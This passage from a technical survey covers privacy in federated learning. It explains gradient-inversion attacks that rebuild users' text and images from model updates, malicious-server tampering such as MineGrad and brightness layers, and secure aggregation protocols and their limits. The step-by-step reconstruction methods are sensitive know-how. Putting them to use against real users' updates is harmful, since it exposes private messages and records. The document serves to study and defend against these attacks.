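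To measure leakage, Wang, Unal and colleagues planted files of invented private facts among the agents' working files. MIXUA's agents opened these files in 11 to 26% of attempts, compared with 8% for agents without memory, but at most 0.02% of checks found a planted fact in a memory where it did not belong. Preferences, such as how a user wants a document laid out, reached other users' memories in about 1 to 5% of checks. The protection depends heavily on the initial split, because a private detail in the reusable part can end up in an entry that everyone reads.

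A support threshold is a simpler rule. In Yang and colleagues' version, a client shares a pattern only if at least n_min of its own records show it, and removes identifiers or adds noise before sending. This suits a hospital, where a pattern found in 20 patients' records says little about any one of them, but it works less well on a phone, where all the records belong to one person. If the owner takes a taxi to the dialysis unit every Thursday, a threshold of ten blocks the lesson about the side entrance for only nine weeks. A better rule for phones would count how many different people support a lesson, but that requires a way to compare their lessons without exposing them.

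Thresholds can also reveal a single record. Suppose n_min is three and an attacker already knows of two cases at a clinic. When the lesson appears, the attacker learns that a third case exists. Differential privacy would limit what the attacker learns. In a literature search through late September 2026, Yang and colleagues found no method for exchanging agents' text or rules that had a formal privacy mechanism. Techniques for generating text with differential privacy exist, but Yang and colleagues know of no one who has applied them to agent memory.

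## Reconstructing a user's data from a model update

A server can sometimes reconstruct the message or photo behind a model update, even though the update contains no readable text. Researchers call this gradient inversion. Most research on it assumes an honest-but-curious server that receives each client's update separately and knows the model the client started from.

### The leak in a single layer

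Linear layers hold most of a neural network's weights. Each output z of such a layer multiplies the inputs x by weights w, adds up the results and adds a constant b, called the bias:

z = w·x + b

Let δ be the error, meaning the rate at which the model's loss L changes with z. By the chain rule, the two gradients are

∂L/∂w = δx and ∂L/∂b = δ

so dividing the first by the second gives x.

Suppose the input is (2, 5) and the error is 0.3. The client sends (0.6, 1.5) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias, and the server divides the weight values by the bias value to get (2, 5). The server doesn't need the correct answer or any information about the other layers. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that an attacker can calculate the input to any fully connected layer (one that connects every input to every output) in this way, whatever the rest of the network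 looks like.

The division fails when the client trains on two examples at once. Suppose the second example is (1, 1) with an error of −0.1. It adds (−0.1, −0.1) to the weight gradient and −0.1 to the bias gradient, so the client sends (0.5, 1.4) and 0.2. Dividing gives (2.5, 7), which is 1.5 times the first input minus 0.5 times the second. The server cannot separate the two inputs because these factors depend on errors it does not know.

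A real layer has hundreds or thousands of outputs, each with its own errors and therefore its own mixture of the examples. If an output responds to only one example, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that example exactly. A malicious server can alter the weights to make this happen, while an honest-but-curious server has to separate the mixtures another way.

### Guessing the input and comparing gradients

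Zhu, Liu and Han introduced a more general attack, gradient matching, in 2019. The server has the same model as the client, so it can check any guess about the client's data:

1. The attacker starts with a random input x, for example an image of pure noise.
2. It calculates the gradient that x would produce.
3. It measures the distance between this gradient and the one the client sent.
4. It changes x slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats this thousands of times.

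The attacker looks for the x that minimises d(∇L(x, y), g), where g is the client's gradient, y is the correct answer for the example and d is a measure of distance. This objective has barely changed since 2019, according to Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*.

A wrong guess can also match the client's gradient. For example, a model with one weight, w = 1, might predict wx and have the loss ½(wx − y)². Its gradient is (wx − y)x, which becomes x² − x if the correct answer is y = 1. If the client sends a gradient of 2, an attacker who starts at x = 1.5 moves up to x = 2, while one who starts at x = −0.5 moves down to x = −1. Both values give a gradient of exactly 2.

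Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients and favoured smooth images over noisy ones. They reconstructed high-resolution images from trained networks, and concluded that averaging over several images or several training steps does not protect users. A year later, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them.

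Text is harder to recover this way than images, because an attacker can change a pixel gradually, but a guess that falls between the tokens "table" and "chair" matches no word. LAMP, an attack from 2022, alternates between adjusting the numbers that represent the words and rearranging the words, and uses a language model to favour plausible sentences. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) ran LAMP on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap between recovered and original words, regardless of order, on a scale from 0 to 100. LAMP scored 68.6 when a client trained on one short sentence and 12.6 when it trained on eight.

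### Finding the tokens in a subspace

Newer attacks on text return to the linear layer. Inside a language model, each token is a list of d numbers, called a vector. In GPT-2, d is 768, and in GPT-J it is 4,096. Each layer's attention step, which lets tokens draw on one another, begins by multiplying these vectors by a weight matrix W_Q. If Z is the matrix with one row per token and Q = ZW_Q, the gradient is

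∂L/∂W_Q = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

This extends the earlier formula to many inputs and outputs at once. Every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors in the batch.

The attacker doesn't know the weights in these sums but can still use the sums to rule out most candidates. Suppose d is 3 and the two tokens are (2, 5, 7) and (1, 1, 2). In both, the third number is the sum of the first two, so the same is true of every mixture of them. With errors of 0.3 and −0.1, for example, the mixture is (0.5, 1.4, 1.9). From two such columns, the attacker can work out the plane that contains both tokens. It then checks which tokens in the vocabulary lie on that plane, and rejects (3, 1, 5), for example, because 3 + 1 is not 5.

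A wrong token such as (3, 1, 4) would pass by coincidence. This is very unlikely when d is in the thousands and the batch has far fewer than d tokens. All such mixtures together form a subspace, which can fill the whole space once the batch has at least d tokens. If it does, every word in the vocabulary passes.

DAGER (Petrov et al., 2024) used this test to recover whole batches of text. It first checks single tokens and then longer sequences. In a model that predicts the next token, each position depends only on the tokens before it, so the attacker can extend a correct beginning one token at a time.

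SOMP is designed for larger batches. Li and Li's attack has three steps:

1. It tests candidate tokens against separate slices of the gradient, one for each attention head (a part of the attention step), and keeps a pool of the most plausible.
2. It assembles the pool into candidate sentences, using both the subspace and a language model's sense of fluent text.
3. It calculates the gradient of each candidate sentence and selects the few whose weighted sum best reproduces the gradient the client sent.

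The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for film reviews on GPT-J. Li and Li ran all the attacks themselves and averaged 50 random batches.

| Reviews in the batch | LAMP | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 88.5 | 94.4 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 69.3 | 88.4 |

With 16 reviews, Li and Li report 76.4 for SOMP and 31.6 for DAGER on a stricter measure that takes word order into account. They call it ROUGE-L, but elsewhere the paper labels some of the same figures for smaller batches ROUGE-2, so it is unclear which measure they used. They also report recovering meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews. At 300 tokens each, 16 reviews contain more tokens than GPT-J has dimensions (4,096), so the subspace test should rule out very little at that batch size. That fits their finding that removing the third step lowered the scores most. The attack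 needs little computing power, taking between 11 and 22 minutes for 16 reviews on GPT-2 with a consumer graphics card.

Several local training steps did not stop SOMP either. The attack still scored 95.7 when the client trained GPT-2 on short film-review sentences for 20 passes through the data (epochs) before sending its update. This is probably because each step's gradient combines the same token vectors, at least in the first layer, so the total change stays in the same subspace. The number of tokens in all the client's data would then matter more than the number of steps. If a phone trained a full model of GPT-J's width, 4,096, on 36 messages of 30 tokens, it would have at most 1,080 token vectors, well below the width. With 405 messages it could have 12,150. This argument assumes plain gradient steps, since Adam's separate step size for each weight would distort the subspace.

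### Noisy and rounded gradients

DAGER's test is so strict that small numerical errors can make every correct token fail. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) found that storing gradients in a 16-bit format, common in training large models, reduced DAGER's score to zero.

TIGER measures how far a guess lies from the subspace that the client's gradient reveals, instead of accepting or rejecting the guess. For each position, it starts from a random vector that resembles typical tokens, runs it through the first 15 layers, and adjusts it to bring the result in each layer closer to the subspace. After 3,000 adjustments from each of 500 starting points, it keeps the best vector and picks the most similar token in the vocabulary. With 16-bit gradients, TIGER's ROUGE-1 score fell only from 99.1 to 94.5.

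Kalikman and colleagues also added random noise to every number in the gradient. They attacked Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, using ten batches of 16-token passages from Wikipedia for each setting. The table shows TIGER's ROUGE-1 scores at different noise levels, given as standard deviations.

| Passages in the batch | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
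| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 85.8 and 93.7 without noise and zero at every noise level. TIGER's lowest scores are hard to interpret because unrelated English texts also share words such as "the".

Splitting the same amount of text into more passages made the attack harder. At a noise level of 0.00005, TIGER scored 91.2 on one passage of 128 tokens and 39.7 on eight passages of 16. Each recovered token helps the attacker find the next, while an error in a passage's first token often ruins the rest of that passage.

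The abstract describes these as the first successful reconstructions in federated learning defended by differential privacy, but the noise gives no meaningful guarantee. No amount of noise gives a guarantee unless clients also cap the size of each gradient, usually by clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C. Kalikman and colleagues describe no clipping and state no privacy budget, the number that measures a guarantee's strength (smaller is stronger).

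If the clients had clipped their gradients to C = 1, the privacy budget for one round would be roughly ½(C/σ)², where σ is the noise level. For the strongest noise tested, σ = 0.001, the budget is about 500,000, whereas useful guarantees usually have budgets in the single or low double digits. Kalikman and colleagues also found that Gemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, so they could have tested noise ten times as strong. The attack might have failed at that level, but the budget would still have been about 5,000.

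### Reconstruction from adapters

An adapter update reveals less than a full model update. The gradient of LoRA's matrix A has only r rows, where r is the rank, and each row is a mixture of the token vectors. At rank 8 the server gets at most eight mixtures per adapted matrix, too few to represent all the tokens in an ordinary sentence. Sami and colleagues note that some earlier attacks worked only when there were fewer training tokens than the adapter's rank. Their own attack, in which the server is malicious, avoids this limit.

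An honest-but-curious server may also be able to avoid the limit. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) describes an attack that first infers which tokens are present from attention patterns in the frozen layers. It then searches for sentences that fit the adapter's gradients and uses a language model to keep them coherent. On GPT-2 Large, BERT and Qwen2.5 7B, the attack scored above 99 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which measure overlap in single words and in pairs of neighbouring words, even with large batches. The tests used three collections of single sentences, so the result may not extend to long messages or documents.

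The evidence that adapters leak data is weaker for images. The attack by Badiya and colleagues depends on the model's positional embeddings, which encode where each patch of an image belongs. Clients usually leave these frozen, so the server gets no gradient that shows where the patches go. To carry out the attack, the server has to tell clients to train the embeddings too, so it must choose the training set-up with reconstruction in mind.

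### Why many image attacks fail in practice

*SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, reviewed the field and tested leading attacks on images. It concluded that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" in practice. It measured reconstruction error with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people, and treated any reconstruction scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

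Their first objection is that many papers assume the client takes one training step on all its data, while real clients take many. With four 32 × 32 images, the error of one attack rose from 0.019 after one local step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. The server receives only the total change in the weights, and the later gradients are computed from weights that have already changed.

Larger images and batches cause a second problem. Du and colleagues proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights, at least one other batch produces exactly the same gradient. ResNet-18, a common image model, has about 11.7 million weights, and a 512 × 512 colour image contains about 786,000 numbers, so a batch of 15 such images exceeds the limit. In practice the attacks failed well below that limit, and worked well only for images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer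 than 30.

The reconstructions often lost the private details. A reconstructed photo of a clock showed the right outline but not the time, and reconstructions of images with text or numbers kept little more than the background. Attacks that used an image generator did badly when the client's images differed from the generator's training data.

For one older model, reconstructions also became useless after about 15 of 100 training rounds. Rounding gradients to 2 bits stopped the attacks on ResNet-18 and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. The general claim that simple processing protects clients is less convincing, because it relies on counting accuracy losses of up to 30% as acceptable.

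Du and colleagues thought the threat to language models was limited because existing attacks mostly targeted models that classify text, large models train on huge batches, and clients often send only adapters. The 2026 attacks weaken the first and third reasons, since TIGER attacked next-token prediction and Chen attacked adapters. The point about batch size applies mainly to data centres, since the GPT-3 batches that Du and colleagues cite held 3.2 million tokens, far more than one person's messages would fill. The finding about early training does not mean language models are safe either, because TIGER and SOMP succeeded against fully trained models.

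Valadi and colleagues, whose latest version dates from October 2026, studied modern image models in more detail. Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish federated learning company that benefits if customers consider the method safe. To address the suspicion that their attacks failed because they were weak, the team built a stronger attack than earlier ones.

Their attack uses a side effect of batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a model by their mean and spread. In training mode, the model uses the mean of the current batch and also updates a stored average:

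new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch mean

The server knows the old average because it sent it. If the client returns the new one, the server can calculate the batch mean as 10 × new − 9 × old. For example, if the average moves from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch mean is 0.80. An attacker can then reject guesses at the user's data that produce a different mean.

Even with this advantage, the attack's success depended on small design choices. It recovered recognisable images from a ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution (the step that scans the image for local patterns), but failed when normalisation came afterwards. The network that normalises afterwards became vulnerable when clients trained in inference mode, where normalisation uses a stored average instead of the current batch's mean. Valadi and colleagues suggest that normalising by the current input makes the gradient depend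 on that input in a more complicated way that is harder to reverse.

They also attacked three object detectors, models that find and label things in a picture. All three resisted the attack in ordinary training, even when the client trained on a single image. Of five modern image classifiers at a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, only Swin-T leaked coarse shapes and colours.

To find out why attacks failed, Valadi and colleagues moved step by step from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. For the detectors in ordinary training, at least one random step reduced the gradient mismatch more than the step towards the true image did in 88 to 97% of comparisons. The mismatch therefore doesn't guide an attacker who starts from noise towards the true image. Two of the classifiers passed this test but still resisted the attacks, possibly because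 many different images fit the same gradient.

Valadi and colleagues tested only images and leave open whether their results apply to other kinds of data. They used one target image per setting and judged success partly by eye, because their similarity score separated good and bad reconstructions poorly. They excluded attackers with image generators or other knowledge learned from similar data, although an earlier attack of that kind reconstructed 224 × 224 images from vision transformers. They warn that the small, low-resolution models common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

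Reconstruction probably differs between images and text because an attacker can check text against a finite vocabulary. A 30-token message is 30 choices from a known list, and a language model has millions or billions of weights whose updates contain information about those choices. The table compares the conditions that affect reconstruction for each.

| Condition | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
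| Batch size | Swin-T leaked with one image and almost nothing with two (Valadi and colleagues) | SOMP's ROUGE-1 was 99.5 with one film review and 88.4 with eight (Li and Li) |
| Local steps | Two to four steps made small images unrecognisable (Du and colleagues) | 20 epochs on GPT-2 still gave a score of 95.7 (Li and Li) |
| Length or resolution | Attacks worked best below 64 × 64 pixels (Du and colleagues) | The subspace test stops working as the number of tokens approaches d; adapters have a much lower limit |
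| Architecture | Normalising before each convolution leaked, normalising after it did not (Valadi and colleagues) | With eight passages, TIGER scored 92.2 on a model that predicts the next token and 71.0 on one that reads text in both directions (Kalikman and colleagues) |
| Training mode | Inference mode made a resistant ResNet-18 and one of three detectors vulnerable (Valadi and colleagues) | Probably matters little, because most language models normalise each token separately |
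| Precision and noise | 2-bit rounding stopped attacks on ResNet-18 (Du and colleagues) | 16-bit rounding stopped DAGER but not TIGER; noise lowered TIGER's score most in larger batches (Kalikman and colleagues) |
| Attacker's knowledge | Correct labels, the batch's statistics or a generator trained on similar images all help | TIGER needs the number and length of the passages (Kalikman and colleagues) |

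No experiment combines all the conditions on a real phone, where a client might train an adapter for several epochs with Adam and send rounded numbers. Until someone tests that combination, an operator should assume a server can recover short texts from an individual update. Photos are unlikely to be recovered when a modern model is trained in the ordinary way with several images per batch, but it remains possible.

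### Whether an update is personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that others are reasonably likely to use to identify them, so the legal status of a model update depends partly on how well reconstruction attacks work.

The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection considered this question in a pilot project it reported on in 2023. Two care providers had used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose. It acknowledged that such attacks are difficult, but the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues present the case as an example of the harm an inaccurate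 risk assessment can do.

The authority had reason to be cautious, because when only two organisations average their weights equally, each can calculate the other's. If one provider's weight is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, the other's must be 0.4. Each provider could therefore attempt the attacks that otherwise require access to the server. The project also used tables of patient data, which the image studies and text attacks do not cover. Valadi and colleagues cite a 2026 government inquiry and write that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the specific risks.

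In Britain, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises organisations to consider whether an attacker could observe gradients, a single client's update or changes in the model over time. It adds that federated learning does not stop personal information from reaching others through the finished model.

In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) jointly published *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*. They advise against assuming that the exchanged data or the resulting models are anonymous, and call for a careful technical and legal analysis of each system. The EDPS describes papers in this series as preliminary assessments, so the advice is not a binding ruling that every update is personal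 data. In practice, it leaves organisations to show that their updates are anonymous. A hospital that cannot do so has to treat sending an update as processing patient data, even though the records never leave its computers.

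## Adding updates without seeing them, and its limits

Gradient inversion works best when the server receives each client's update separately. Secure aggregation prevents this by having clients disguise their updates so that the server can calculate the total but cannot read any single update. Federated averaging needs only totals. Each client multiplies its weights by its number of examples and sends the result along with that number, and the server divides the total of the multiplied weights by the total number of examples.

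The standard protocol comes from Google, in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017).

### Masks that cancel

Suppose phones A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask: 3 for A and B, −2 for A and C, and 4 for B and C. The first phone in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it.

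- A sends 5 + 3 − 2 = 6.
- B sends 7 − 3 + 4 = 8.
- C sends 1 + 2 − 4 = −1.

The server adds 6, 8 and −1 and gets 13, the same as 5 + 7 + 1, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

Masks this small would reveal something about each phone's number. If the server knew that every mask lay between −4 and 4, it could work out that A's number was between −2 and 14. The real protocol therefore draws masks from the whole range 0 to R − 1 and wraps around to 0 after R − 1. With R = 100, C sends 99 instead of −1, and the total of 113 becomes 13. Every masked number is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, whatever the phone's real number is.

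An update with a million numbers needs a million masks per pair. To avoid sending them, the two phones agree on a short seed, and each expands it into the same long list of random-looking numbers. They agree on the seed using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which the server relays their messages but cannot work out the seed from them. For example, A picks the secret number 6 and publishes 5⁶ mod 23 = 8 (the remainder after dividing by 23). B picks 15 and publishes 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19. A calculates 19⁶ mod 23 and B calculates 8¹⁵ mod 23, and both get 2. The server sees only 8 and 19. With the much larger numbers used in practice, nobody knows a feasible way to calculate the shared number from the published ones.

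### When a phone drops out

If C disconnects after agreeing on its masks, the server has only 6 + 8 = 14, which is 2 more than the 12 that A and B together hold, because the masks they shared with C, −2 and 4, have not cancelled. The server could ask A and B for those masks, but they might disconnect too.

Each phone therefore gives the others pieces of its secret key in advance, using a method called secret sharing. To share the secret 7, a phone can draw a line that starts at 7 and rises by 4 at each step, then hand out the next three heights, 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them are enough to find the line and its starting height, 7, but one alone is consistent with every possible secret. Bonawitz and colleagues use a version in which any t of the n pieces are enough to recover the secret.

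Another problem is that the server can learn a slow phone's private number. If the server assumes that C has dropped out, it rebuilds C's masks. If C's −1 then arrives late, the server can calculate −1 − 2 + 4 = 1, which is C's private number. To prevent this, each phone adds a second, personal mask and shares pieces of that mask's seed as well. With a personal mask of 10, C sends 9, and removing the pairwise masks gives 11 instead of 1.

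The full protocol has four steps:

1. Each phone sends its public keys to the server, which passes them on to the others.
2. Each phone splits its secret key and its personal seed into pieces and sends them to the others, encrypted, through the server.
3. Each phone sends its masked update.
4. The server announces which phones finished. For each phone that finished, the others return pieces of its personal seed. For each one that dropped out, they return pieces of its secret key. The server removes the remaining masks and obtains the total.

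A malicious server could tell some phones that C had finished and others that it had dropped out, and so collect both kinds of piece. To prevent this, phones sign the list of those that finished and reveal nothing unless at least t of them signed the same list. If t is more than half of all phones, the server cannot collect enough signatures for two different lists. With 1,000 phones and t = 501, the total contains at least 501 updates. If up to 333 phones may be working with the server, t has to be at least 667, and the total contains at least 334 updates from honest phones.

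### What the protection costs

Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, each client's traffic is 1.73 times the size of the unprotected update. Most of the increase comes from sending each masked number in 26 bits, because the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can be that long. Keys and pieces add about 11% of the original size.

This overhead cancels part of the savings from compression. With 1,024 clients, an update rounded to 4 bits per number would need 14 bits per number. Sending only the largest changes no longer helps unless all clients choose the same positions, because a masked zero looks like any other number and clients still have to send it.

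Dropouts greatly increase the server's computing time. In a single-threaded prototype with 1,000 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, the server needed 4.9 seconds when every client finished, 181 seconds when 10% dropped out and 414 seconds when 30% did. For each missing client, the server has to regenerate the masks that client shared with every remaining client, which at 30% dropout means 300 × 700 = 210,000 masks. At the same rate, adding up updates to the 76 MB adapter from earlier sections, which has 19 million numbers, would take about 22 hours on one processor core with 30% dropout.

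*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduced this overhead by having each client exchange masks with only a few others. The number of partners grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. If the server follows the protocol, a billion clients can take part with the same overhead per client that the 2017 protocol had for a thousand. Google has trained several Gboard models this way, according to its white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023).

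### Clients that send one message

Phones still have to stay connected through several steps. If ten phones a second become available, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and by then the first may have disconnected. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues at Google, 2024; presented at CRYPTO 2025) lets a client such as a phone send one message and leave. A small committee of clients or independent servers carries out the remaining steps.

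1. The committee publishes an encryption key. Its members split the matching decryption key between them.
2. Each client encrypts its update with a fresh short key of its own, encrypts that key for the committee, and sends both.
3. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys.
4. The committee decrypts only the total of the keys, which unlocks only the total of the updates.

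If A, B and C use the keys 20, 50 and 40, they send 25, 57 and 41, which add up to 123. The committee reveals that the keys add up to 110, and subtracting this from 123 leaves 13. In the real scheme, one short key covers an update of any length, so longer updates do not give the committee more work. For an update of 100,000 numbers, each client uploads less than 500 KB and the server takes 407 milliseconds per client.

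Because anyone can add the encrypted keys, a dishonest client working with the server could isolate another client's key. Suppose a fourth client, D, submits the negative of the sum of A's and B's encrypted keys as its own. The committee then decrypts 20 + 50 + 40 − 70 = 40, which is C's key, and the server can read C's number. Willow blocks this by requiring each client to prove that it knows the key it sent. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in this part of Willow's security argument and showed that these proofs need a stronger property than Willow had assumed.

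A malicious server could also submit one client's key as if it were the total. Willow uses a second group, the verifiers, to check that the server has counted each client only once. The verifiers' total work grows with the number of clients. Hafezi and colleagues replaced most of that work with a proof of under 60 KB that covers 8 million clients and takes less than a second to check.

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a related design that Google announced on 27 May 2026. Each client sends one encrypted message, and the server adds up the messages inside a TEE. Committees of clients help decrypt the total, with noise added. Contributions are never decrypted individually, so if the TEE fails, an intruder finds only encrypted contributions. The TEE also lets outsiders check that the server runs the published code. Google is using the system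 to measure how well Android's on-device safety classifiers work, not to train models.

### How a total can expose one person

Secure aggregation hides everything except the total, but the total can be enough.

The sum of several clients' gradients is the gradient of one larger batch, so the attacks in the previous section still apply to it. If two hospitals each train for one step on four film-review-length texts, the sum is the gradient of a batch of eight, a size at which SOMP scored 88.4 out of 100. Five hundred phones with 1,000 tokens each are much safer, because together they contribute 500,000 token vectors and the subspace test fails at far fewer. Even with a large cohort, Bonawitz and colleagues note that the server may learn that someone typed a particular word, without learning who. If the word is a rare surname, it may identify the person anyway.

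A malicious server can also fill the cohort with clients it controls. If it runs B and C, it can subtract their 7 and 1 from 13 to get A's 5. Bonawitz and colleagues' protection against a malicious server assumes a public directory of keys, so that the server cannot impersonate registered phones. The directory helps only if an independent party checks that each entry belongs to a real phone. Gboard's system does verify that contributions come from genuine devices, but Google runs that check, so it protects against outsiders but not against Google itself. Willow has no directory of ordinary clients. Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that fake clients remain possible and suggest adding noise as a mitigation.

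A server can work out one client's update without fake clients by comparing the totals of two cohorts that differ only by that client. If A, B and C total 13, and A and B alone total 12, then C's value is 1. In training, updates change from round to round, which makes the comparison less exact, but a malicious server could send out the same model twice to keep them similar. Hospitals that return every round are more exposed to this than phones, most of which take part once.

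The server can also learn A's number by sending the phones different models, even if all three follow the protocol correctly. If B and C receive a model that makes their updates zero, they send 0 − 3 + 4 = 1 and 0 + 2 − 4 = −2. A still sends 6, so the total is 5, which is A's number. One remedy is to derive each pair's mask partly from a fingerprint of the model, so that the masks cancel only if both phones received the same model.

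That remedy fails if everyone receives the same tampered model. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a layer that sorts images by brightness. Each of its outputs responds only to images above its own brightness threshold. Suppose three phones each hold one image, with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the thresholds are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first output's gradient contains all three images, and the second's contains the brighter two. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the darkest image, which the linear-layer division then recovers. This works on summed updates because summing keeps each output's gradient separate.

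The layer has to grow with the cohort. If M thresholds divide N images into equally likely ranges, an image is alone in its range with probability (1 − 1/M)^(N−1). With 128 thresholds, this probability is 78% for 32 images and practically zero for 32,000 images from 1,000 phones. Isolating 37% of the 32,000 images would take about 32,000 thresholds. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, the layer would then have 98 million weights, which is hard to hide on a phone.

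### MineGrad: tampering with adapter training

Sami and colleagues applied both kinds of tampering to clients that train LoRA adapters. In their attack, MineGrad, the server alters the frozen model once, before clients download it, and can alter the adapter in every round.

A normal language model mixes information between tokens, which makes individual tokens hard to separate. The tampered model passes each token's vector through unmixed and adds a marker to it, with one entry of about 100 and one of about −100 in places that no other position in the text uses. The server sets the adapter so that the gradient of each column of the matrix B is a weighted sum of the token vectors, where each weight is the product of two chosen entries. That product is about 10,000 in size for the targeted position and about 1 or less for the others, so the column reveals almost exactly one token. The server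 rescales the result, subtracts the marker and looks up the word. A rank-4 adapter reveals four tokens per layer, and the attack uses four layers to recover 16.

The main tests covered text classification with four older language models and five datasets. The attack recovered 16-token texts from separate updates almost perfectly on three models and slightly less well on the fourth. It recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens with eight texts per batch, and between 42 and 52% with 64.

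To test secure aggregation, Sami and colleagues sent two users the tampered adapter and gave everyone else an adapter whose matrices A and B were both zero. Each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor, so those users' updates were exactly zero. The server recovered all the tokens in 16-token texts and 80.2% of those in 32-token texts. The results were the same for 25, 50, 75 and 100 users, as expected, because the zero updates add nothing to the sum.

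Other defences had mixed effects:

| Defence | Result on 16-token texts |
|---|---|
| Noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 | Attack still accurate |
| Removing the smallest 99% of gradient entries | No effect |
| Randomly dropping 10% of attention connections | 92–95% of tokens recovered |
| Randomly dropping 40% of attention connections | 58–63% of tokens recovered |
| Clipping gradients to 1 | Attack failed |

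Noise probably has so little effect because the tampered model produces very large gradients. Clipping would shrink them, so it is a promising defence, and differential privacy requires it anyway. But clipping a whole gradient to a maximum length leaves its direction unchanged, and Sami and colleagues recover tokens from direction alone when clients use the Adam optimiser. An adapted attack might therefore still work if clients clip their gradients but add no noise.

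The evidence for images is weaker. Reconstructions of 32 × 32 images had an average LPIPS error of 0.20 to 0.21. Sami and colleagues consider them close to the originals, but Du and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The attack also makes the model useless for its real task. Sami and colleagues argue that this would not prevent the attack, since phones train unattended at night and one round is enough. They did not test whether a client could detect the tampering. An adapter with two zero matrices would be easy to spot because it cannot learn anything.

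### Checking the model before training

Wang and Li argue that malicious servers are a limited threat because their attacks either leave visible traces or depend on unusual conditions. Standard software for loading weights rejects or ignores layers that the client's copy of the model lacks, which blocks the brightness layer. Layers altered to pass images through unchanged are easy to spot because each filter has one large number and the rest are near zero.

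SEER, an attack from 2024, is harder to spot because the attacker trains the tampered model instead of designing it by hand. It can isolate one image from a batch of 512 more than 90% of the time. Wang and Li trace this success to batch normalisation, which few modern models use. They calculate that without it, an attacker would isolate an image in about 37% of attempts. Even at that rate, five independent attempts against a hospital that joins every round would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. Wang and Li also argue that several local training steps overwrite the tampering, but they rely on earlier findings and did not test this themselves.

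Their detector runs on the client before normal training starts:

1. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples.
2. After each step, it records the mean, spread and largest value of the weights in the layers that attackers usually target, and of the outputs of any batch normalisation layers.
3. It calculates a Z-score for each figure, meaning how many standard deviations it lies from its earlier average.
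4. If any Z-score exceeds a threshold, the client sends nothing in that round.

The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Wang and Li report detection figures for one attack on one image model, ResNet-18. The highest Z-score under attack was about 97 billion, while an untampered model stayed below 4,000 throughout training. That gap is convincing for this attack. An older check, which looks for one example whose gradient dominates the batch, also caught this attack but missed the brightness layer.

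Wang and Li's results don't establish their claim that the detector covers all known attacks of this kind. They give no threshold or false-alarm rate, and no results for SEER or for language models. MineGrad would be a particularly hard test because the frozen weights never change in adapter training, so tracking their changes over five steps wouldn't reveal tampering. The detector would have to monitor the adapter and the activations, or compare the frozen model with a trusted published copy. No check of the model can detect fake clients or comparisons between cohorts, because neither requires a tampered model.

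### What the user still has to trust

By itself, secure aggregation protects the phone owner from an honest-but-curious server. The guarantee in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* requires the server and enough participants to follow the protocol, and the key exchange to be correct. To prevent misuse by its own staff, Google relied on access controls, code reviews and approval by several people, and its reviewers enforced minimum cohort sizes.

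If the server may be malicious, the owner has to trust that:

- most of the cohort consists of real people's phones that are not working with the operator;
- everyone received the same model, and nobody designed it to leak;
- the operator does not compare totals from overlapping cohorts;
- the app on her phone runs the protocol as described, including any check of the model.

Committees shift some of this trust to their members. In Willow, a majority of members must be honest, and the operator must not be able to choose members who will cooperate with it.

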